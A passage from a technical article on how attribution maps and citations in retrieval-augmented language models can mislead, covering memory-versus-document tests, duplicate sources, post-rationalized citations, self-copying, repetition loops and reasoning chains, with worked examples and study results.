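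Abbas and colleagues tested six models and found that between 1.2% and 15.7% of each model's testable claims came from memory. In the Qwen2.5 family, the rate was 1.2% for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and 13.3% for the largest (14 billion). Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, about twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size.

These rates depend on how far the false date is from the real one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the dates were two to five years apart, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date may be reasonable, and the model might have followed the passage if the date had been plausible. Abbas and colleagues accept this and describe the result as resistance to contradicting evidence.

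The test can also give a wrong result if a copy of the original fact remains. In an early version, the researchers edited the text of the passages but not their titles. A passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029. If the model answered 2016, the test counted it as an answer from memory, though the model could have read it in the title. Fixing this cut the rate of answers counted as memory for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

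Even a careful edit shows only whether the model's memory or the documents would determine the output if they disagreed. In ordinary use they mostly agree, and the model may then draw on both.

### Two documents with the same fact

Duplicate sources hide influence much as prior knowledge does. Suppose documents A and D both state that the Halden bridge opened in 1931. The probability of "1931" is 0.92 with both documents, 0.91 with either one alone, and 0.02 with neither.

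Leave-one-out scores each document by what happens when only that document is missing:

0.92 − 0.91 = 0.01.

The Shapley value averages what a document adds when it comes first and what it adds when the other is already there:

½ × [ (0.91 − 0.02) + (0.92 − 0.91) ] = ½ × (0.89 + 0.01) = 0.45.

Document A's scores of 0.01 and 0.45 are both correct. Withdrawing document A would hardly change the answer, as its score of 0.01 indicates. But the two documents together raised the probability by 0.90, and there is no reason to give either one more of the credit, so each gets 0.45.

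Either number can mislead a reader. Removing both documents would make the answer very unlikely, but two scores of 0.01 may suggest that the model answered from memory. A score of 0.45 may give the impression that removing one document would cut the probability by half, when it would barely change it. Each document's Shapley value also shrinks as the number of copies grows. If ten websites carry the same news agency report and together raise the probability of a word by 0.90, each gets 0.09, and a map might show all ten faintly even though together they strongly influenced the word.

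The opposite happens when documents matter only together. In the earlier town hall example, document A says the bridge opened in the same year as the town hall, and document C dates the town hall to 1931. The table compares the two situations.

| | Duplicates (A and D) | Combination (A and C) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "1931" with both | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| With either one alone | 0.91 | 0.02 |
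| With neither | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Fall when one is removed (leave-one-out) | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Rise when one is added to neither | 0.89 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.45 | 0.45 |

For two documents, the Shapley value is the average of the two rows above it, so it does not distinguish duplicates from a combination. Leave-one-out does, but its scores add up to 0.02 for the duplicates and 1.80 for the combination, although the joint effect is 0.90 in both cases. Reading the 1.80 as two independent contributions, or the 0.02 as no contribution, would be a mistake.

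Support for an answer can also come from two documents combined. Documents A and C together support the answer, but neither states when the bridge opened, so a program that compares the answer with one document at a time would find no support for it.

The model's memory can also be part of a combination. If a document says that the Golden Gate Bridge opened in the year Amelia Earhart disappeared, the model can supply 1937 only if its training supplied the year of her disappearance. Removing the document would lower the probability of "1937", so the map would colour the sentence, even though the document doesn't contain the date. Asking the model separately about Earhart would reveal what came from memory, which no edit to the document would show.

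Duplicates are common in practice. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which calculates a Shapley value for each document and output token, notes that documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap. Abbas and colleagues think this overlap is one reason deletion did poorly at separating claims the model remembered from claims it took from the passages. Even with 64 random deletions per claim, ContextCite ranked pairs of these two kinds of claims correctly only 50.7% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B, about the same as guessing.

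*MaxShapley* (2025), which aims to share credit among an AI search engine's sources, handles overlap differently. It splits the answer into key points, has a language model rate how well each source supports each point, and calculates Shapley values from the best rating for each point. If two sources cover the same point with ratings of 1.0 and 0.8, they get 0.6 and 0.4. This may be a reasonable way to divide a payment, but the shares measure support rather than use, so a source could get credit for a fact the model could have stated without it.

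### Do models cite the documents they use?

A citation in an answer may not show where a statement came from. In the earlier example about the Joker, pasted words changed the citation number but not the answer.

Wallat and colleagues call a citation post-rationalized if the model answers from memory and then finds a document that agrees. They looked for such citations in Command R+, Cohere's 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer from documents. The model answered real user questions, each with five Wikipedia passages as sources. The researchers took short statements for which it had given citations, such as "Emperor penguin", and added them to the end of documents that offered no evidence for them. Then they asked the questions again.

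The model repeated the original statement in 63% to 70% of cases. When it did, it cited the doctored document for it at these rates:

| Where the researchers pasted the statement | Cited for that statement |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A relevant document that the model had not cited | 57% |
| A document that the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The paper's headline figure, that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalized, comes from this test. The researchers had planted extra text to induce such citations, so the figure doesn't estimate how often they occur in ordinary answers. Another possible explanation for the result is that the model read the answer in the real evidence, which was still in the prompt, and attached the wrong citation number. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes the extra text doesn't change how the model reaches its answer.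 Khan and Bhuyan later reproduced the test and added a control that the original lacked.

The false-date test gives better evidence that models attach citations to remembered facts. Asked when the Seljuk Empire began, Qwen2.5-7B wrote 1037, the correct year, but cited two passages that Abbas and colleagues had changed to say 1866. The four models with at least 3 billion parameters attached citations to between 89% and 100% of remembered claims, and did so about as often for claims taken from the passages. The presence of a citation therefore didn't indicate whether a claim came from memory or from the passages.

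Abbas and colleagues tried four entailment models as automatic support checkers, and none reliably separated remembered claims from the rest. They say this is because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with it. That explains the result well for ordinary documents, where a passage can support a claim even if the model remembered it. It doesn't fit this experiment, because none of the passages that Qwen2.5-7B cited for its remembered claims contained the remembered value. The checkers must have overlooked the conflicting dates, and a simple comparison of numbers would have done better.

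In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked inside Llama-3.1-8B for the cause of its citations. They gave the model each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with a similar sentence about something else. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured whether each change made the model more likely to write an opening bracket, which starts a citation, or a full stop.

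Copying the internal state at the word "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. The model seems to mark a name in the question if the same name appears in the document. The internal state at the answer word, "Kampala", did not have one of the strongest effects on the citation. Van Dort and Heuss had expected it to be central if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from there.

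They could also change the citations without affecting the answers much. Strengthening the relevant components by 20% produced more than 90% of the missing citations in one set of failures. Weakening the most important ones by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations and slightly reduced accuracy.

This suggests that citing is partly separate from answering, but van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced the answers, so they can't say how far the two processes overlap. The documents in each pair also differed in both the name and the answer, so a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would test name matching more directly. Someone who wants the map for the answer would select "Kampala", not the citation number after it, because the two may have different maps.

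### Uncited documents

*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) describes a system that compares a model's citations with the effects of removing documents. In the main example, Qwen2.5-3B receives ten documents and must say whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It correctly answers that both were American and cites the right two documents.

The software then removes one document at a time, has the model write a new answer, and calculates

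influence = 0.8 × (change in wording) + 0.2 × (change in citations),

where each change runs from 0 for no difference to 1 for nothing in common. By this measure, one of the cited documents was influential and the other was not. Seven of the eight uncited documents were influential. Faizan and Alharthi suggest that passages about other American filmmakers may have made "American" a more likely answer.

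The example is weaker than it looks. The cut-off for "influential" is normally the median score of the ten documents, so about half will pass however large their effects are. The average score here was 0.97 and no score can exceed 1, so even the lowest must have been about 0.65 or higher. Removing the supposedly weak document therefore also changed much of the answer. If removing almost any document does this, the score may reflect unstable wording more than the use of evidence.

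Comparing the probabilities of one fixed answer would avoid this problem, but the software that ran the model didn't provide those probabilities. Faizan and Alharthi also switched off the removal step when they ran the system on 7,405 questions, so they have no estimate of how often such gaps occur.

Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) provide stronger evidence in *Citation Failure in LLMs* that models omit relevant documents. They gave 18 models questions, each with about 20 documents, and knew in advance which documents the answer required. To separate poor citing from poor answering, they counted only the questions that a model answered correctly.

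When one document was enough to answer a question, nearly all models with at least 3 billion parameters cited it more than 95% of the time. On questions that required chaining two to four facts, GPT-5.2 cited 87% of the necessary documents, Qwen3-32B 76% and Llama-3.3-70B 49%. An example question asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document says that Kinshasa is the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. The models tended to cite the document with the final answer and omit those that supplied the earlier steps.

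An omitted document may still have influenced the answer, or the model may have already known that Kinshasa is the capital. The benchmark can't distinguish these cases because it measures support and its instructions require models to cite evidence even for facts they already know. Buchmann and Gurevych expected prior knowledge to make citations worse. On two of the datasets, prior knowledge improved citations for some models and worsened them for others, and on the dataset with chains of facts it improved them.

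The methods that used attention weights to recover the missing documents, including AT2, had the same weakness and did worse on the earlier steps of a chain. A document that contains the answer word for word is easier for the model to find and easier to recover from the map.

Citations that better support an answer aren't necessarily better evidence of what influenced it. *Reading Citations from Attention* takes citations from a single attention head and describes them as faithful. They scored between 82.7 and 86.4 out of 100 on a standard test, well above citations that the models wrote themselves. But the judge, GPT-4o, checked whether the cited sentences supported the answer. The test didn't involve removing those sentences, so it can't show that the model depended on them.

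### Can each word be traced to memory or documents?

Several researchers have tried to divide an answer between the supplied documents and the model's memory. *Lost-in-the-Later* (Tao, Hiatt and colleagues, 2025) splits answers into short factual sentences, counts a sentence as contextual if the documents entail it, and counts all others as memory. With factual documents in English, 72% to 76% of sentences from four ordinary chat models were contextual, compared with 50% to 55% for two reasoning models.

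This measures support, so a sentence that the documents state counts as contextual even if the model already knew it and wrote it from memory. Tao and colleagues also tested the models on documents made false by swapping the names of people and places. The models could hardly have learned those false statements in training, so a sentence that repeats one is good evidence that the documents influenced the model. Among the chat models, 65% to 69% of the sentences were still contextual. Some of these may not have involved a swapped name, but the small drop suggests that the models had mostly been following the original documents too.

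*Parameters vs. Context* looks for single tokens where the documents make the model less certain. In its test on questions with false passages, it takes the answers that match either the model's memory or the passages and reports the share that match memory. This share was 31% for Qwen2.5-7B, 44% for Llama-3-8B and 56% for Mistral-7B. Abbas and colleagues found a memory rate of only 8% for a Qwen model of the same size, but they used different questions, edits and scoring rules. A memory rate therefore means little without a description of the test.

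The method can then adjust the prediction at the flagged tokens towards memory or towards the documents, which moved Llama's memory share anywhere from 10% to 72%. This is evidence that the flagged tokens include many of those where the model chooses between the two sources. But the method works only where the sources conflict, because a document that agrees with the model's memory usually makes the model more certain.

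Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, also cover cases in which memory and documents agree or complete each other. They instruct a model to answer only from the document, only from memory, or from both. By comparing its hidden states under these instructions, they learn one direction that represents the document and another that represents memory. If c and p are the sizes of a token's components along the document and memory directions, then

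memory share = p / (c + p).

In models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, tokens near the final answer leaned towards the document when it contradicted the model's memory, and towards memory when the two agreed. Passages with made-up content leaned strongly towards memory. Intervening on the memory direction reduced such content, so that direction appears to affect what the model writes.

The shares always add up to 1, so even a comma that depends little on either memory or the document gets divided between them. When memory and the document agree, both lead to the same word, so the output can't confirm the split. Islam and colleagues can show that the hidden state resembles the one the model has when it answers from memory, but not that the document made no difference.

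### Which check settles which question?

Most of the ambiguous patterns on a map call for a different experiment, not a more accurate score.

| Pattern on the map | Open question | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Dark answer word | Do the documents support it? | Read the coloured passages in full, together if there are several, and see whether the statement follows |
| Blank word that the documents state | Would the model have followed the documents? | Put a plausible false value in every copy of the fact, including titles, and ask again |
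| Blank word that the documents don't state | Is it true? | Look it up elsewhere |
| Dark answer word, but every document is pale | Are there duplicates? | Remove all the documents that contain the fact at once |
| Several dark documents for one word | Is each one enough, or are they all needed? | Run the model with each document alone |
| Cited document is pale | Did the model use it for the statement or only cite it? | Select the words of the statement, then change the fact in the cited document and its duplicates |
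| Uncited document is dark | Did it affect the facts or only the wording? | Keep the answer fixed and compare the probabilities of the factual words with and without the document |

Some of these checks require a new answer for every claim, so it would be convenient to use attribution scores to decide which claims to check. Abbas and colleagues calculated when this is worthwhile. If missing a remembered claim is c times as costly as flagging a sound one, flagging pays only when the proportion of correct flags is above

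1 / (1 + c).

If a false flag and a missed claim count as equally bad, flagging is worthwhile only when more than half of the flags are correct. The highest share on any of the six models was 45%, because remembered claims are rare and even a fairly good score also flags many sound claims. If a missed claim counts as three times as bad as a false flag, more than 25% of the flags must be correct. With that weighting, flagging reduced the weighted total of errors by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, but by no more than 7% for any other model.

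## What do maps show when the model draws on or repeats its own earlier words?

A map can leave a fact in the documents unhighlighted because the model learned it in training, because a second document also contains it, or because the model has already written it in its answer. When the model writes the second sentence of an answer, the first sentence is part of its input, so those earlier words can receive attribution that would otherwise go to the documents.

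### How credit moves to the answer

In an example from Sarti and colleagues, a model continues "To innovate one should" with the idiom "think outside the box". The full scores for this example show the shift word by word.

| | think | outside | the | box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on "innovate" | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Total score on the model's own earlier words | 0 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
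| Probability of the word | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

"Innovate" strongly influenced the choice of "think", which led to the rest of the sentence. The scores are reasonable at every step, but a reader who looks only at those for "box" may conclude that "innovate" had little effect on how the sentence ends.

Idioms are an extreme case because each word nearly determines the next. In the invented scores for the bridge answer, the generated prefix gets 0.70 of the score for "and" but only 0.15 for "steel", since "is made of" doesn't determine the material.

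Scaling can exaggerate the shift. Many tools scale the scores for each output token so that they add up to 1. If the documents have a raw score of 3 and the prefix has 1, the documents get 75% of the credit. If the prefix's score later rises to 3, their share drops to 50%, although their raw score hasn't changed.

### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen argues that a set of attribution scores has no fixed meaning until someone states which question it answers. The paper calls such a statement an Attribution Contract. It has five elements, whose initials spell SCOPE:

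- **Score**: the number to explain, such as a token's logit or log-probability.
- **Conditioning**: what the software holds fixed while it calculates the scores.
- **Output**: the token or passage to explain.
- **Process**: how the model generates text. Most models write from left to right, but a diffusion language model fills in masked positions over several rounds, so one could also ask which round settled on a particular word.
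- **Eligible features**: the pieces of input that can receive a score.

In Nguyen's main example, a model translates "The dog is black" into French as "Le chien est noir". The table gives three contracts for this translation, all with the same model, text and method (Integrated Gradients).

| | Next-token map | Prompt-only map | Whole-sentence map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Log-probability of "noir" | Log-probability of "noir" | Log-probability of the whole translation |
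| Held fixed | Nothing | "Le chien est" | The whole translation |
| Output | "noir" | "noir" | "Le chien est noir" |
| Process | Left to right | Left to right | Left to right |
| Eligible | Prompt and generated prefix | Prompt | Prompt |

In the next-token map, most of the colour falls on "Le chien est", because those words help to predict what kind of word comes next. In the prompt-only map, it falls on "black". The model still reads "Le chien est", but the software holds this prefix fixed, so it can't receive a score.

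Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading a next-token map as if it were a prompt-only map. Suppose a model includes a made-up fact in its summary of a document. A developer draws a next-token map for the false word and finds most of the colour on the summary's earlier words and little on the document. The developer may conclude that the document had nothing to do with the error, and try to change how the model picks its words. A prompt-only map might highlight a sentence in the document that misled the model, which calls for a different fix.

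The prompt-only map is also limited, as Nguyen mentions in a footnote, because its scores add up only to the prompt's contribution given the prefix. For "box" in the idiom, that contribution is probably small, because "think outside the" makes the word nearly certain with almost any prompt. If the software rescales the scores to use the full range of colours, "innovate" could look very dark while explaining a tiny change in probability. Neither map of "box" shows the influence that reached it through "think".

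Contracts also clarify how existing tools differ. ContextCite scores only the supplied text, while Inseq usually scores the generated prefix too. If their maps of the same answer disagree, both may be correct, because the tools score different text.

### How much credit did the model's own words get?

To measure the effect of these choices, Nguyen had the model OLMoE-1B-7B answer 120 factual questions from the dataset Natural Questions Open, in at most 16 tokens each. Integrated Gradients then scored the input for every answer token. In the next-token maps, the average shares of attribution mass were:

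| Part of the input | Share |
|---|---|
| The model's own earlier words | 29% |
| The question | 25% |
| The system prompt (general instructions) | 10% |
| The chat template (markers that separate the parts of a conversation) | 36% |

Much of the template's share fell on the beginning-of-text marker, which acts as an attention sink. If the template is excluded, the model's own words make up 45% of what remains.

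The 29% measures how much highlighting readers could misread. Nguyen presents it as a measure of the extent of the self-attribution fallacy, but the fallacy is a mistake that readers make, and the experiment had no readers. The prompts also contained no source documents, so the figure doesn't measure how much attribution shifts from retrieved passages to the answer itself.

Nguyen then held the prefix fixed and calculated the scores again. This changed the order of the prompt's tokens. The new ranking had a correlation of only 0.63 with the old one, and on average just over half of the top five tokens were the same. The order changed because Integrated Gradients follows a path from a blank input to the real one. In the next-token version, the prefix also starts out blank, while in the prompt-only version it is there from the start, so the model responds differently to the prompt along the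 way. Hiding the colours on the answer's own words therefore doesn't turn a next-token map into a prompt-only one.

The choice of score mattered about as much. Nguyen compared maps based on a token's logit, log-probability and probability, and found correlations of 0.47 to 0.62 between their rankings. The probability and log-probability maps disagreed most. At any single point, their gradients rank the input tokens identically, because the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by the probability. But Integrated Gradients averages gradients over many points, and using the probability gives more weight to points where the token is already likely, so the final rankings can differ.

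All these shares are also approximate, because the scores behind them don't add up exactly. Integrated Gradients scores should sum to the difference in output between the blank and the real input, but with 200 points on the path between the two inputs, the median error in the total was 47% of that difference. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and that selection can change abruptly along the path. Keeping the selection fixed reduced the median error to 17%. With only 50 points, the error was 121%, or 37% with the selection fixed.

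The rankings were still useful. Deleting tokens in order of score lowered the output faster than deleting them at random for 91% of answer tokens, and adding them back in that order beat a random order for 78%. How well the scores added up had little to do with how well they did on these tests.

### Does the prompt fade as the answer gets longer?

Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, measured how much the model drew on the prompt and how much on its own earlier words at each position in an answer. They sampled five answers from Qwen3-4B for each of 40 prompts from AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. Their method breaks part of the model's calculation into many small features, each tied to one input token, and scores each feature by multiplying its activity by its gradient. They then added up the sizes of these scores separately for the prompt and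 for the answer so far.

At first, most of the attribution went to the prompt. The prompt and the answer's own earlier words had about equal shares around the 25th generated token, and by the 30th the prompt had roughly 45% and the answer's own words 55%.

A 45% share for the prompt doesn't necessarily mean that the model is losing track of the question. One of the questions, "Who sang the song 'If god was one of us?'", is about a dozen tokens long. With a prompt of that length, 45% comes to nearly 4% per prompt token, while the other 55%, spread over 29 earlier answer tokens, is about 2% each. On average, a prompt token would still score about twice as high as an answer token.

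A second measurement supports this. Cho and colleagues tracked the total size of the prompt's scores without comparing it to the answer's. The total was largest for the first one or two generated tokens and had fallen by less than half at position 31. The prompt's share shrinks partly because the amount of other text keeps growing.

This experiment, like Nguyen's, used short prompts without source documents. Retrieved passages of several thousand tokens could keep a larger share of the attribution for longer, or most of their attribution could fall on irrelevant words, as in the password test.

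Machine translation research has compared the two kinds of input for longer, because a translation system also reads both the source sentence and its own translation so far. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) tested the effect of replacing the translation so far with a random, unrelated sentence. The scores on the source became more spread out, and even a short random beginning tended to make the system hallucinate.

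This suggests that a word may be a hallucination if it depends heavily on the translation so far and little on the source. *On the Hallucination in Simultaneous Machine Translation* (2024) measures this by dividing the highest score on any earlier word of the translation by the highest score on any source word. Because this ratio compares single words, it should depend less on length than a ratio of total scores would.

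But a translation with a high source score can still be wrong. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) caused hallucinations by making small changes to the source sentences, such as misspellings. The source's share of the scores was about 0.1 higher for the hallucinated translations than for the original ones.

### When the answer gives the same date twice

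Suppose the model gives a longer answer to the bridge question: "The bridge opened in 1931 and is made of steel. In short, it is a steel bridge that opened in 1931." The date came from document A. The table gives invented probabilities for both mentions of the date, with and without the documents.

| | With documents | Without documents | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First "1931" | 0.92 | 0.02 | 3.83 |
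| Second "1931" | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The second mention scores almost zero because the first "1931" is still in the prefix when the software removes the documents, so the model can copy the date from there. On a map, the first date would be dark and the second blank, although both ultimately come from the same sentence in document A.

If the other words are held fixed, the probability of writing the date both times is 0.92 × 0.95 = 0.874 with the documents and 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018 without them. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is 3.88, which is also the sum of the two log ratios in the table. A score for the whole answer therefore includes the documents' full effect, but a token map assigns nearly all of it to the first mention of the date.

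A prompt-only map has the same problem. It holds the prefix fixed, including the first "1931", so it can explain at most the small remaining effect. A reader who wants to know where the second date came from can select the first one instead.

MIRAGE would select the first "1931" and cite document A for that sentence. In the second sentence, "steel" and "1931" both repeat earlier words, so both might miss the cut-off. A system that adds citations could therefore leave summaries and conclusions uncited.

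### How models copy

One mechanism behind such copying is the induction head, an attention head that continues patterns from earlier in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes how it works with a head in an earlier layer, which adds to each token information about the token before it. If the current token appeared earlier in the text, the induction head attends to the token that followed it there and makes that token more likely to come next.

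In the longer bridge answer, the model has just written "in" and is about to write the second date. Document A and the answer's first sentence both contain "in 1931". In both places, the earlier head has marked "1931" as a token that follows "in". The induction head can therefore attend to either or both, and it copies from a document in the same way as from the model's own text. A map of its attention weights might colour both copies of "1931", but it wouldn't show whether either was necessary for the prediction.

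The evidence for the full mechanism comes mostly from small models. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), removing induction heads from a model made only of attention layers harms its ability to learn from examples in the prompt. In larger models the mechanism is more complex, but it still works by matching earlier sequences.

*France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) studied induction heads in Llama-2-7B, a more typical language model. When a sentence repeated an item in a list of alternatives, the heads attended strongly to the item's earlier mention. They showed no such attention in control sentences.

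Models can also copy an idea without copying its words. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second type of induction head that copies whole words or concepts instead of single tokens. When they disabled the heads that copy tokens, models paraphrased text instead of repeating it word for word. So the second sentence of an answer might copy the first in different words, such as "in the early thirties", and a search for repeated words would miss it.

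Models may also copy words that recur across the retrieved texts. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Retrieval Robustness for Retrieval-Augmented Image Captioning*, studied SmallCap, a system that finds captions of similar images and gives them to a language model along with the new image. In one case, three of the four retrieved captions mentioned an elephant, and the system wrote "elephant" although it didn't fit the image.

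Li and colleagues then gave the system three captions at a time and looked at "majority tokens", words that appear in at least two of them. The majority tokens appeared in the output 86% of the time when two captions were relevant and one came from a random image, but 21% of the time when only one was relevant and two came from a random image. Integrated Gradients gave majority tokens higher scores on average than other retrieved words.

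The 86% is weak evidence of copying, because words shared by two relevant captions probably also describe the image. The 21% is stronger evidence, because those words came from captions of an unrelated image, though a few may have fitted by chance. Changing the input gives the clearest evidence that irrelevant captions influenced the output. SmallCap's quality score fell by up to half when it received randomly chosen captions instead of none.

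### Loops

Sometimes a model copies itself over and over. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured how this builds up in a model with 750 million parameters. They repeated a sentence such as "I love oranges" up to 100 times in the input and recorded each word's probability in every copy. After one repetition, more than 90% of the words were more likely than they had been the first time, even in sequences of random words. The probabilities rose with further copies, then levelled off. Sentences that were already likely in the first copy reached high probabilities fastest.

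In the bridge example, if the model got stuck repeating its answer, the probability of "1931" would approach 1 with or without the documents. Only the first copy would have any colour, so the blank part of the map would grow as the model repeated itself.

The repeated words would also distort a relative cut-off like MIRAGE's. For the bridge answer's ten original scores, the cut-off for counting a token as context-sensitive is 1.71. If the model wrote the same ten words three more times and they all scored zero, the cut-off would fall to 0.76. Tokens that scored too low to be coloured before might then pass only because the model had repeated itself.

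Researchers have published two kinds of striped plots of repetition, which are easy to confuse. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) plots the probability that a fine-tuned GPT-2 would repeat each earlier word at every step. Repeated phrases appeared as clear stripes, and the model grew more certain of its choices towards the end. A dark cell means that the model was likely to repeat an earlier word, but it doesn't establish that the word's earlier occurrence was the reason.

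*LoopGuard* (2026), which presents a method for breaking loops, shows attention weights instead. During a loop, narrow vertical stripes appear in many heads and layers because successive output tokens attend to the same short stretch of repeated text. These plots are closer to an attribution map, though they have the usual weakness of attention maps.

Loops still occur in much more recent models than GPT-2, especially on tasks that invite them. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, built a set of 700 problems, including long division to many decimal places and logical paradoxes, and counted how often models fell into repeating digits or statements. Some of the results, in per cent of problems:

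| Model | Repeated digits | Repeated statements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1 | 44.9 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4 | 4.3 | 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 19.0 | 0.8 | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 9.1 | 6.3 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 4.4 | 0.3 | 4.7 |

These rates are far higher than on ordinary competition mathematics, where the same models looped between 0% and 7% of the time. The comparison between commercial and open models is rough because only the commercial ones ran with their default settings. As of December 2026, all of these models have successors.

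Duan and colleagues examined attention in a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to see what keeps a repetition loop going. The model attended mostly to the start of the text and to the last 128 tokens. Once those recent tokens consisted of repetitions, they received more and more attention. The researchers conclude that the model's attention to its own recent words sustains the loop. That is plausible, but part of the increase may occur simply because every new copy adds more repeated tokens to attend to.

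They also found that the hidden states of the model's sentences began returning to the same few clusters before the model repeated any wording. Someone looking for repeated words on a map would therefore notice the looping late.

Identical repetitions can come from different mechanisms. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of 16,000 sentences and always took the most likely next token. The model ended up in a loop in 82% of cases. They then put two copies of each looping phrase into a new prompt, which made the model produce the same loop. The model's confidence was high from the first repetition in the natural loops, but started low and then climbed in the prompted ones.

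The attention heads differed as well. One head promoted repetition in the natural loops but suppressed it in the prompted ones. Two others contributed to both kinds of loop, but in the natural loops they reached full strength only after the phrase had appeared twice. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a natural loop may begin for some other reason and then trigger the ordinary copying mechanism. If so, a map of the fifth copy may show little about why the model wrote the second copy.

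### Did the model copy the document or itself?

To find out where the second "1931" came from, we have to measure its probability after removing the documents, after removing the first "1931", and after removing both. Removing only the documents isn't enough, because the model could still copy the first "1931". The table gives the probability in each case for four possible models, using invented numbers.

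| | Nothing removed | Document A removed | First mention removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either copy is enough | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| The model copies its own answer | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| The model goes back to the document | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| The model knows the date | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

A score based only on the first two columns would colour the date in the third row, where the log ratio is 2.76, but not in the other three. The last two columns show how those three differ. In the first row, the document and the first mention behave like duplicate sources and share the credit almost equally, with Shapley values of 0.475 and 0.445.

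Deleting only the date from the first mention could leave a broken sentence, so it is better to rewrite the sentence without a date, for example as "The bridge is open and is made of steel". The software must then reprocess everything after the change, because the words that followed the original date may carry information about it that the model could still use.

Replacing the first "1931" with "1928" makes Document A and the answer disagree, so the model's next choice shows which of them it follows. Like the false-date test, this shows only what the model prefers when the dates conflict.

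All these tests keep the rest of the answer fixed, so they measure only what the second date depends on directly. In the second row of the table, the model copied the date from its own answer, but the first mention came from document A. Removing document A and letting the model write a new answer shows whether the whole answer depends on it. If the new answer gives "1928" twice, both dates in the original answer depended on document A.

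The experiments described here each cover part of this test. Xu and colleagues varied the number of copies but had no source documents. Nguyen and Cho and colleagues compared the credit given to prompts and answers, also without source documents. Li and colleagues used retrieved texts but studied repetition in those texts, not in the answer. It is therefore still unclear how often a repeated claim in a real retrieval-based answer comes from the document and how often it comes from an earlier sentence in the answer.

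Finding out takes only four runs if all the documents that state the fact are treated as one group and all the earlier mentions as another. Testing every combination of three documents and four earlier mentions would take 2⁷, or 128, runs.

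## Can maps show how a chain of reasoning links an answer to its sources?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is part of the generated prefix, so the answer may only repeat a conclusion the model has already written. A map of the answer then highlights that conclusion and may highlight almost nothing in the document that supports it.

Suppose the model in the earlier town hall example reasons before it answers:

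- Step 1 (from document A): The bridge opened in the same year as the town hall.
- Step 2 (from document C): The town hall opened in 1931.
- Answer: 1931.

The answer depends on both documents, but the model can copy "1931" from step 2. Concluding from a map of the answer that the documents played no part is the self-attribution fallacy.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, measured this effect with Qwen-3 8B. The model had to follow a chain of variables (X2 = X1, X3 = X2 and so on) scattered through a long text, and it answered correctly with or without written reasoning. As the reasoning got longer, the share of attribution that fell on it rose from about 80% to over 90%. They then ranked only the input tokens by attribution and counted how many of the relevant ones were in the top 10%. The ranking recovered 26% of them when the model answered directly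 and less than 10% when it reasoned first. A random ranking would recover 10% on average, so after reasoning the map no longer helped to find the source.

The fall in the recovery rate is the more worrying result. Longer reasoning can receive a larger share of the score because it has more tokens, but that wouldn't change the ranking of the input. But all these figures come from a single example, and the paper is inconsistent about how the recovery rates were calculated. According to the main text, they come from AttnLRP, which passes scores backwards through the network, while an appendix describes a method that deletes text.

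### Tracing the answer back through the steps

One remedy is to trace the sources of the reasoning as well as the answer. The software scores how much the answer drew on each reasoning step and how much each step drew on each document, then multiplies the scores along each route from document to answer. The table gives invented scores for the town hall example, with each row adding up to 1.

| Text to explain | Question | Document A | Document C | Step 1 | Step 2 |
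|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Step 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | – |
| Step 1 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 | – | – |

In a map of the answer alone, document C scores 0.02. But there are four routes from document C to the answer:

- directly: 0.02
- through step 2: 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42
- through step 1: 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01
- through step 1 and then step 2: 0.70 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.007

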